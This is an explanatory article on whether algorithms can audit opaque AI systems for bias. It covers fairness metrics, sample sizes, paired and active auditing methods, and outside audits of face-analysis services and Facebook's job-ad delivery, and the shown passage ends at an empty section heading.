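# Can algorithms audit black-box AI, and what standards must come first?

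## What would it mean for an algorithm to audit a black box?

An AI system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works, because its workings are secret, too complex to follow, or both. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, and courts in some US states use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Someone who gets an unfavorable result is unlikely to learn whether the system treats one sex or race worse than another, because a single result looks the same either way. One proposed remedy is an AI watchdog, which is software, often itself an AI model, that tests or monitors another AI system. A watchdog could run thousands of invented applications through a hiring tool in an afternoon and compare the results for men and women. How much such a test can show depends partly on why people can't see how the system works.

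### Secrecy and complexity

Jenna Burrell of UC Berkeley distinguished three kinds of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning, and later writers still build on them. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, describes them. Intentional concealment means a developer keeps parts of the system, such as the training data or the algorithm, inside the organisation. Technical illiteracy means the person examining the system lacks the training to understand it. Cognitive mismatch means people cannot follow the system's reasoning, because machine learning adjusts very many quantities at once by mathematical optimisation, while people reason in fewer steps about things that have meanings.

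Technical illiteracy can be remedied by sending someone who can read the system, but concealment calls for disclosure. The usual example of concealment is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if trade-secret protection did not prevent it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It let judges keep using the tool, but required written warnings about its limits and forbade them to treat the score as decisive. A law that forced the vendor to open the model would let reviewers check it, but would not make it fair.

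Disclosure does much less for a large neural network, a program built from simple units whose connections carry numerical weights that training adjusts. Suppose the company publishes every weight. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who could in principle understand such a machine may still fail in practice, because it has too many units, weights and interconnections to inspect fully. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) add that even a network's designers, with full access to its training, may not understand how it learned. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to quite different results, each adjustment affects the next, and the process depends on the particular training data. Because these properties are basic to how networks learn, Stein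 and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible.

Their argument is about how a network came to be the way it is. They treat this as separate from which real-world patterns the finished network encodes, which is mostly what an auditor looking for bias needs to know. A person can test a machine without knowing its history. Still, the case shows that having a model's weights is different from understanding the model, and that a transparency law can provide the weights without the understanding.

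Burrell did not expect any single tool to solve the problem. DataEthics, in *How the machine 'thinks'*, quotes the article's conclusion, which calls for a mixture of regulation, audits of the code and, more importantly, of how the algorithm functions, more transparent alternatives, and public education. The emphasis on function makes room for watchdogs, because a tester with query access, meaning permission only to send inputs to a system and read its outputs, can study behaviour that nobody can work out by reading the weights. Deeper levels of access may still reveal things that behaviour does not show.

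### What an audit is

An audit examines a system against a stated criterion and produces a finding that others can rely on. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the American car industry as an example. Federal agencies check vehicles against safety and emissions rules, and they check the fuel economy figures that manufacturers publish. The rule or published figure exists before the test begins, and buyers can act on the result without testing the car themselves.

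*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system. It reserves "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that a claim is accurate or that a standard has been met. By this definition, a benchmark score, which is a mark on a fixed set of test questions, is not an audit on its own. The paper covers safety and security at the leading AI developers, but the distinction also applies to a hiring tool. Finding that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of a sample of CVs is a measurement. It becomes part of an audit once someone has decided what figure is good enough, confirmed that employers are using the version tested, and taken responsibility for a conclusion.

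An explanation, unlike an audit, gives the reason for a decision, usually in one person's case. For example, a bank may explain that it refused a loan because of a past bankruptcy. That explanation may be true even if the bank's system overlooks bankruptcies in men more often than in women. The pattern would show up only in a comparison across many applicants.

Who carries out an audit affects how much its finding is worth. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the provider (the company that builds or supplies the system), external auditors, whom the provider hires, and third-party auditors, whom the provider neither chose nor paid. They count regulators, journalists and non-profit groups among the third parties. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses different categories. A first-party audit is the company's own, while a second-party audit is done by the other side of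 a contract, such as a public agency that wants to check a product before buying it. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit, however damaging it is to the company. *Outsider Oversight* also notes that some people apply the label "third party" to a consultant on the company's payroll, so when a press release uses the term, it helps to check who paid for the audit.

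More independent auditors tend to know less about the system they audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's statements about its own system may draw on inside information but are less credible than those of a party with no conflict of interest, while outside assessors often lack the access they need. Automating the audit does not remove this problem. The provider, the hired firm and the outsider could all run the same watchdog program, but in each case a person with particular interests would choose the inputs and decide whether to publish the results.

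### Measuring a difference between groups

The simplest bias audits count how many members of each protected group receive a favourable decision, such as an invitation to interview. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. The share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision is its selection rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women.

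An auditor can compare those rates by subtraction or by division. Subtraction gives the demographic parity gap, here 30 − 21 = 9 percentage points. Demographic parity means that the chance of a favourable decision is the same for every group, so a gap of zero satisfies it. With more than two groups, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software toolkit for measuring fairness, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest. Division gives the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. It is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70 for the women and, by definition, 1.00 for the men. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted this ratio for audits of hiring software in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For tools that only give scores, DCWP replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that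 scores above the median of the whole sample.

The two measures can lead to different verdicts on the same tool. If it selected 90% of the men and 81% of the women, the gap would still be 9 points but the ratio would rise to 0.90. If it selected 10% and 1%, the gap would be the same but the ratio would fall to 0.10. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. An auditor who applies it would flag two of the three versions of the tool, while one who tolerates any gap under 10 points would pass all three, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

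The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides people up. In DCWP's worked example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.979, which looks harmless. When DCWP splits the same applicants by both sex and race, the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789, based on 7 selections out of 17 applicants. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Broad categories may therefore hide a disparity, but narrower groups may be so small that a single decision makes one appear.

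Neither number measures whether the company selected the right people, either. In an example Fairlearn takes from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, a company chooses carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, but hires from both at the same rate, so the gap is zero. The carelessly chosen recruits will later do worse on average, and their group will acquire a poor record because of the company's negligence.

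### Where the idea of AI watchdogs came from

The proposal that AI should oversee AI is about a decade old in its present form. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni made it in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*. They noted that societies put supervisors over workers and principals over schoolteachers, and argued that AI systems also need oversight, which people alone cannot provide. They gave three reasons. AI systems keep learning after release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines faster than anyone could follow. The systems are also opaque, and the article cites Burrell's three kinds of opacity. Finally, they increasingly act without human approval, as when an automatic brake stops a car for a danger that is not there.

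Etzioni and Etzioni called the overseeing programs "AI Guardians" and described several kinds. An interrogator would investigate after something had gone wrong. For example, a company that had bought several hundred drones and seen a series of that maker's drones crash would use one to find out whether the cause was sabotage, a design flaw or the drone's software. An auditor would review the decisions of a system in use, such as the hospital software that helps determine treatment in intensive care, which a doctor may hesitate to overrule for fear of a lawsuit. A monitor in a self-driving car would make sure the car did not learn to speed from the human drivers around it. The article also describes an enforcer, which could alert a negligent military contractor's clients or suspend its clearance, and "ethics bots" that would infer a person's moral preferences from their conduct and apply them.

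A guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it guards, as long as the system cannot outwit it. Etzioni and Etzioni compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable even though it is far cruder than the wiring it protects. But a breaker trips at a current that an engineer fixed in advance, and the monitor in the car can similarly use the legal speed limit. A guardian checking for bias has no such threshold unless somebody supplies one. Etzioni and Etzioni saw at least part of this problem, since the research they called for included expressing laws and values in formal terms and compiling legal and ethical dilemmas labelled with the desired outcome. Their article described no functioning guardian.

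They answered the old question of who guards the guardians by giving humans the final say. They argued that every system, overseeing or overseen, should have an off switch, and that the people who build and use the technology should have final authority over it because they are responsible for it. This is reasonable, but an off switch helps only someone who can tell that the overseeing system has gone wrong, and people needed that system because they could not follow the one underneath. Builders and users also often have the most to gain from a clean result. Alan Shark, a public policy scholar, argues in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* that human judgement must remain the final arbiter. He also worries that two models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots.

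In July 2019 Oren Etzioni returned to the subject in *Wired*, writing with Michael Li. *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited* proposed a narrower and more practical scheme, in which outsiders would automatically query AI systems with hypothetical cases, real or synthetic. An auditor could check, for example, whether a decision changes when the defendant's gender does, or when loan applicants live in a historically minority neighbourhood. Regulators could require an interface for such queries on any system that makes high-stakes decisions. Etzioni and Li preferred this to relying on explanations, because a neutral party would ask the questions and the company would not have to reveal its trade secrets. Audits could also test explanations. If Netflix says it recommended one series because a viewer watched another, an auditor can check whether everyone who watched that other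 series gets the same recommendation. They did not think audits would replace explanations, since a patient with a cancer diagnosis will want to know the reason for it.

Changing one detail and asking again is an attractive test, partly because it is easy to automate, but it does not measure the same thing as a selection rate. For example, a hiring tool might ignore the applicant's sex but mark down anyone with a gap in employment, and more of the women might have such gaps. Switching "male" to "female" on an application would change nothing, so the tool would pass. The same tool might select 30% of the men and 21% of the women, and fail a test based on the impact ratio. A watchdog could run both tests correctly and get opposite results. Somebody has to decide which test bears on discrimination, or whether it is fair to count employment gaps at all.

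Whether algorithms can audit black boxes is therefore two questions. The first is whether a program that sends inputs and reads outputs, perhaps with some access to the inside of the system, can reliably detect a disparity even when the provider would prefer that it didn't. Statistics and computer science can help answer this. The second is whether people have settled which groups the program should compare, which measure it should use, and how large a disparity is acceptable. Cen and Alur deliberately set this second question aside, taking the content of an audit as given so they can concentrate on access and evidence. Shark asks whether governments, industry consortia or independent third parties should set the standards for AI auditors, and leaves the question open.

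## How much can a program learn from a system's answers alone?

The simplest way to test a black box is a sampling audit, which requires only query access. The auditor draws a set of inputs, called the audit set, sends each one to the system and compares selection rates across groups. If the provider answers honestly and the auditor queries the same version that customers use, the remaining problems are mostly statistical.

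### Sample size and margin of error

The auditor first has to decide which people the audit is about. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) calls this group the target population. It is usually the people the system will judge, such as loan applicants in the area where a lender operates. If the auditor can't sample those people at random, the conclusions hold only for the people the auditor could sample. For example, a test on graduates of one university might measure a hiring tool's treatment of those graduates very precisely but be wrong about everyone else.

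Next, the auditor picks people at random within each protected group, so that small groups are not represented by only a handful of people. The program then submits their data, calculates each group's selection rate (the share of people who receive a favourable decision) and subtracts one rate from the other. Unlike measures that count mistakes, this comparison doesn't require data on who would have been a good employee or a reliable borrower. It also often requires fewer people. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates (the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies) as to compare selection rates.

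A different random sample would have produced a slightly different gap. The standard error measures how large that chance variation typically is. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The usual margin of error is 1.96 times this figure on either side of the measured gap. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true gap.

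With selection rates near 50% and 200 people in each group, the standard error is 0.05 and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 people per group, or 24 times as many.

The hiring tool selected 30% of 1,000 men and 21% of 1,000 women. That 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the auditor had tested only 100 of each, the margin would have been 12 points, and the same gap could have been due to chance. With 1,000 people per group, the tool's impact ratio of 0.70 has a 95% range of roughly 0.60 to 0.82. An auditor could therefore be confident that the tool selects men at a higher rate, but not quite confident that the ratio is below the four-fifths line.

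A margin of 2 points also does not mean that the audit will reliably catch a gap of 2 points. If the true gap is exactly that size, the measured gap will fall inside the margin about half the time. Singh and colleagues therefore plan an audit around its power, which is the probability of detecting a gap that really exists. Their formula includes a tolerance, meaning the largest gap the auditor will accept. For two equal groups with selection rates near 50%, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it works out at

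people per group ≈ 3.92 ÷ (true gap − tolerance)²

The auditor can't work out how large the audit must be until somebody has set the tolerance. If a tool has a true gap of 5 points, detecting it with a tolerance of zero takes about 1,570 people per group. If the tolerance is 3 points, showing that the same tool exceeds it takes about 9,800 per group.

When the sample is too small to settle the question, the verdict depends on what the auditor presumed at the start. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare this to the burden of proof in law. In the audit with 100 people per group, the gap was 9 points with a margin of 12, so gaps of zero and 20 points are both within the range. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies will therefore clear it, while one who presumes the opposite will withhold approval. Only the second presumption gives the provider a reason to supply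 more evidence.

### Small and intersecting groups

These sample sizes apply to each group, so the total grows as the auditor divides people more finely. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, which at 4,800 people each would require an audit set of 192,000 people. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. At the 5% level, a tool that treated everyone alike would fail about two of 40 tests on average.

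Auditors run short of data on real people, even if queries cost little. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' medical risks, sorted its test patients into 78 overlapping subgroups. Half of the subgroups had about 308 patients or fewer, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. For a rate near 50%, comparing a group of 30 with even a very large group leaves a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. An auditor can invent more patients, but then the test measures how the model treats invented patients, who are only as realistic as the auditor's knowledge of real ones allows.

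*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for it to be possible to find evidence of bias. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 6 rejections to show a statistically significant disadvantage. If it rejects half of people overall, the group needs 9. If it rejects 90%, as a selective employer's tool might, even 10 rejections out of 10 would not be statistically significant. The smallest group that could show a disadvantage would then be 35 people, all of them rejected, because the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one side of a 5% test.

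Their method uses the ordinary margin of error for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. They compared this method with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. The tests used data on criminal defendants and on incomes, with each dataset split at random 20 times. For one small group of defendants, the 10-point threshold signalled bias in about half of the splits, although the margins were too wide to support a finding in any of them. For one large group in the income data, the threshold missed a gap that was small but statistically clear.

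To avoid arbitrary thresholds, Ferrara and colleagues count a gap as a violation whenever chance is unlikely to explain it. This works better for small groups than for large ones. Hardly any system has exactly equal selection rates, so with a million queries per group, an auditor would find nearly all systems in violation, some for gaps of a fraction of a percentage point. Singh and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by including an explicit tolerance.

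### Paired testing

A sampling audit compares people who differ in many ways besides sex or race. Paired testing removes those other differences. The auditor copies each application, changing only the name or sex, then submits both versions and counts how often the decision changes.

Social scientists developed the approach to test human employers. Cen and Alur describe a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. Those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names. Software is easier to test this way, because a team of recruiters would need days to judge thousands of pairs of résumés and might be more careful than usual if they knew about the test.

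Pairing also makes each query more informative. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs, and the tool makes the same decision for both applications in 960 of them, selects only the man in 35 and selects only the woman in 5. The gap is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. With separate samples of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selection rates near 30%, the margin would be about 4 points, so a 3-point gap would fall within it. The auditor should also report the 40 changed decisions, because if they had split 20 to 20, the gap would have been zero even though the name had affected 40 decisions.

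However, a paired test gives a narrower finding. A system can pass one and still fail a sampling audit, like the tool that marked down gaps in employment. Names may also suggest age or social class, so a changed decision isn't always about race or sex. Changing only the name can also make an application unrealistic, for example if "Mary" becomes "Mark" but the CV still lists a women's college. If the auditor changes the college too, the two applications differ in more than one respect.

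In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that tests built from hand-written templates are too far removed from real use to be reliable for tasks that depend on context. Outsiders can't run paired tests on some systems because they can't alter the inputs. For instance, a lender's model might fetch an applicant's credit history directly from another company. Cen and Alur note that researchers then look for natural experiments, real events that changed one thing and left the rest much as it was.

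### Active auditing

Both methods use inputs chosen in advance. In active auditing, software uses the answers so far to choose the next query. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income above a secret cut-off between £0 and £100,000. The auditor asks about £50,000, then about £25,000 or £75,000 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten queries locate the cut-off to within about £100. If the auditor already knows how men's and women's incomes are distributed, they can then calculate the gap in approval rates without running thousands of test cases.

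Yan and Zhang (2022) propose this idea in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They assume the auditor knows the target population and the family of models the black box belongs to, but not which model in the family it is. The program keeps track of every model in the family that fits the answers so far, and finds the largest and smallest gaps they would produce. If the two are close enough, it reports the midpoint. Otherwise, it sends the query that will leave the fewest further queries in the worst case. Finding the best query is computationally infeasible for large families, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster approximate method.

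The reduction in queries depends on how simple the black box is. Random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Yan and Zhang studied linear models, which score an applicant with a weighted sum of d features and compare the score with a cut-off. When the features follow a normal distribution within each group, the number of queries needed grows with d or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, apart from logarithmic factors. For a model with 20 features and a permitted error of 2 percentage points, these terms are 20 and 2,500, before constants.

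The advantage can disappear for very flexible models. Yan and Zhang measure flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible combination. They proved that when this number is much larger than 1/ε², there is always some model and population for which no choice of queries does substantially better than random sampling. A model this flexible can treat every applicant as a separate case, so its answers about some applicants may reveal nothing about the others. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, but the theorem is about the worst case, and real systems may be more regular.

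Hartmann and colleagues tested this on language models with a method called Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA). It estimates the gap between two groups in ranking quality, known as AUC, rather than in selection rates. For a filter that scores comments for toxicity, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. To compare AUC between groups, the auditor must already know which comments are toxic and which group each one concerns.

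BAFA first queries a small, balanced sample, then trains two small stand-in models to reproduce the black box's scores on it. It pushes one model towards the largest gap that still fits those scores and the other towards the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. BAFA then queries the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains them and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

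The first case study used a comment filter that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The second used a commercial language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to match short biographies to occupations, and the gaps between men and women were about 0.02 to 0.045. The table gives the number of queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below the permitted level. Stratified sampling draws at random within groups, while power sampling follows a plan adapted from Singh and colleagues.

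| System and permitted error | BAFA | Stratified sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment filter, 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 8,436 |
| Comment filter, 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 932 |
| Biography matching, 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5,396 |
| Biography matching, 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 356 |

The most striking saving, 41-fold, is in the first row, but the figure is rough because the 95% range for stratified sampling in that row runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. Most of the saving came from the stand-in models rather than the choice of queries. Using stand-ins with an ordinary stratified sample took 457 queries, 13 times fewer than stratified sampling alone.

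The commercial model is the more realistic test, and the results there are more modest. A permitted error of 0.05 is larger than the gap, so an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would have met it. Even an error of 0.02 is as large as the smallest of the gaps. BAFA was also less accurate than plain sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the stand-ins were so unlike the model they imitated. For the same reason, Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating BAFA's range as a guarantee when the stand-ins and the model differ in design. The repeated training also needs a lot of computing power, which is a drawback for a method meant for charities and journalists. Still, needing 340 queries instead of 1,748 helps anyone who pays by the query or wants to repeat the audit after every update.

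### Bias probes

Providers may object that an auditor who sees enough individual answers could copy the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose that the provider return only comparisons. The auditor submits one person from each group, such as a man and a woman. The provider replies +1 if the system selects only the man, −1 if it selects only the woman, and 0 if it selects both or neither. The average reply over many random pairs equals the demographic parity gap. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, about 23.7% of replies will be +1 and 14.7% will be −1. The difference is 9 points, the same as the gap between the two selection rates. Unlike in paired testing, the man and the woman need not resemble each other.

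A bias probe is a learned description of how these comparisons come out across different kinds of people. The auditing program keeps every candidate description that fits the system's answers so far, and queries only pairs for which those descriptions predict different results. It can then report the overall size of the disparities and where they are concentrated. On data about criminal defendants, for example, it estimated larger disparities for non-white people with several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu caution that such patterns do not show that a feature caused the disparity.

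They also proved a lower bound on the number of queries any auditor needs, however cleverly the program chooses them. Roughly, the number grows with how many kinds of pair the system could treat differently without changing its answer on any other, because the auditor has to check each of those kinds directly. The auditor can skip kinds that are too rare to matter at the permitted error. A second term in the bound grows with the overall variety of the possible patterns. The bound applies to learning the whole pattern of comparisons. An auditor who wants only the size of the gap can still use random sampling, where the number of queries needed doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

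In experiments on three public datasets, the method usually estimated the gap more accurately after 1,000 queries than direct sampling did. When the true model was on a finite list of candidates, an auditor who reconstructed the model could sometimes do better, with essentially no error. The audited systems were small classifiers that Ajarra and Basu trained themselves, so it is unclear whether bias probes would work on a large language model.

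### Questions that answers can't settle

These audits don't require anyone to understand how the system reaches its decisions. Cen and Alur compare query access to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole vehicle behaves without an inspection of each part. With query access, an auditor can check whether selection rates differ between groups and how well a system performs for an unusual population. If records of real outcomes are available, the auditor can also check whether people given a 70% risk of reoffending do reoffend about 70% of the time. A sampling audit still works if the provider retrains the system or replaces its algorithm, but the auditor has to run it again.

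Answers reveal much less about why a system behaves as it does. A paired test can show that changing a name changes a decision, but not whether the cause was biased hiring records, a badly chosen training goal or a faulty component that reads the documents. Each would need a different repair. Cen and Alur also accept that queries reveal nothing about what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. A person challenging a decision may need this kind of evidence.

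Untested inputs are a further difficulty. Random samples are good for estimating averages, such as selection rates, but some standards apply to every case. Individual fairness, for example, requires a system to treat similar people similarly, and Cen and Alur write it as a condition on all possible pairs of people, so one bad pair breaches it. An auditor may find such a pair, but can't conclude from a clean sample that none exists. If 3,000 random queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or 1,000 people for a tool that screens a million. That limit holds only if future applicants resemble those in the sample. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor could remove all doubt by trying every possible input, but a tool that reads free-text CVs has far too many to try.

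## What have outside audits of commercial systems found?

### Face analysis

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing test sets and did not describe the training data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited all three using the query access available to any software developer.

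Buolamwini and Gebru built their own audit set because 80% and 86% of the people in two widely used photo collections had lighter skin, so a system could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. The table shows the share of faces that each service mislabelled.

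| Company | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought all three services fairly accurate. The audit set included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives IBM's 34.7% a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap. Poor photographs might have explained it, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Every error Microsoft's service made there was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini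 and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because facial shape or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data could also have caused them.

They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). By then all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy had improved too.

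Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. These figures resemble those of the named companies a year earlier, which suggests that publicity led the named companies to improve. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved without being named. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that publicity had an effect.

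A small choice of method can greatly change an audit's results. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. The fixes also applied to a narrow task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, from most of the industry, on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

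### Facebook's job ads

An advertiser on Facebook writes an ad and chooses an audience. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees it, using an automated auction based on the advertiser's bid and the ad's estimated relevance to each person. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) investigated this second stage, which advertisers do not control, by buying more than $8,500 of ads as ordinary customers.

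In the main employment test, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job for 24 hours, with the same audience and bidding strategy for each. Each job had five versions of the ad, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman, or no people. Facebook reported viewers' sex to advertisers but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records to build an audience in which a viewer's location indicated their race.

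The audience for the lumber job ads was about 90% male and 72% white. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for the taxi driver ads was 75% Black.

A lopsided audience for one job ad would not have proved much, because women and men may use Facebook at different times and other advertisers may pay more to reach women. Budget alone also changed the audience. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads, the audience was over 55% male on very low budgets and under 45% male on high ones. But the job ads all ran at once and competed for the same people, so these factors applied equally to each, and the differences between the jobs' audiences had to come from the ads themselves.

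Outside tests rarely reveal how a system produces its results, but a further experiment by Ali and colleagues revealed part of the mechanism. They took stereotypically masculine or feminine pictures and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When the ads were aimed at all US users, men made up about 60% of the people shown the invisible masculine pictures and about 45% of those shown the feminine ones. Viewers' reactions could not have caused this difference, because the squares looked the same to them. Facebook's software probably classified the images and used them to predict who would be interested.

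Ali and colleagues called their finding "skew" and left open whether it was unlawful discrimination. They made no claim about job ads in general, since they had tested only their own. Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, later tested real vacancies. Arab News reported that in the group's British test, 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. The imbalance was smaller for pilots (75% men) and psychologists (77% women).

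Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes a second round of tests, in which the group's only targeting instruction was to show the job ads to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, says in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the vacancies came from the job site Indeed and that the pictures and wording were gender-neutral.

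Across six countries, men made up 90.9% of those who saw the mechanic ads and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ads, according to Ekklesia. In the Netherlands, 97% of those who saw a receptionist ad were women. In France, women were 93% of the audience for preschool teacher ads and 6% of the audience for mechanic ads (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Global Witness, a campaign group, chose some of the most stereotyped occupations for its test. But anyone with an advertising account could repeat it, and Napolitano notes that others found similar patterns in Germany and Switzerland.

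### The rulings and Meta's defence

Global Witness and women's rights groups took the results to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage.

Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, explains that the Institute accepted the outside tests as enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut and failed to. This division of the burden of proof suits black boxes, because Global Witness could show a disparity from outside but only Meta had the records to explain it. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it. The ruling is not legally binding,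 as Dotto points out in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, but a court hearing the case would have to consider it.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, also found indirect discrimination. Its decision is dated 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The watchdog gave Meta three months to act, and the company replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options" (HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

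Meta said in its defence that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an ad. Napolitano reports that the company compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The argument has some merit, because if fewer women click on mechanic ads, a system built to find clicks will show those ads to fewer women, even if nobody at Meta intended it. The tests also did not measure how many women would have liked to see the ads.

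But the comparison is weak in two respects. First, the sports brand chooses its magazine, whereas Global Witness asked for all adults and Facebook narrowed the audience. Second, a gardener who is curious about sport can buy the sports magazine, but Facebook users have no comparable way to find the ads they are missing, as Ali and colleagues pointed out in 2019. A woman who wants to be a mechanic may never learn of the vacancy because Facebook's software predicts that people like her won't be interested. Whether a difference in average interest justifies this is a legal and moral question that measuring the audience more precisely would not answer.

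Meta has changed its system where it came under enough legal pressure. It settled a US Justice Department case by agreeing to develop a new way of delivering housing ads, under court supervision. Dotto reports that after US lawsuits, the company modified its algorithm for housing, employment and credit ads in the United States. Global Witness objected that Meta had not made the same changes elsewhere. The first ruling in Europe came nearly six years after Ali and colleagues' study, which had already identified the problem and described a method for measuring it.

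### Language models that screen applicants

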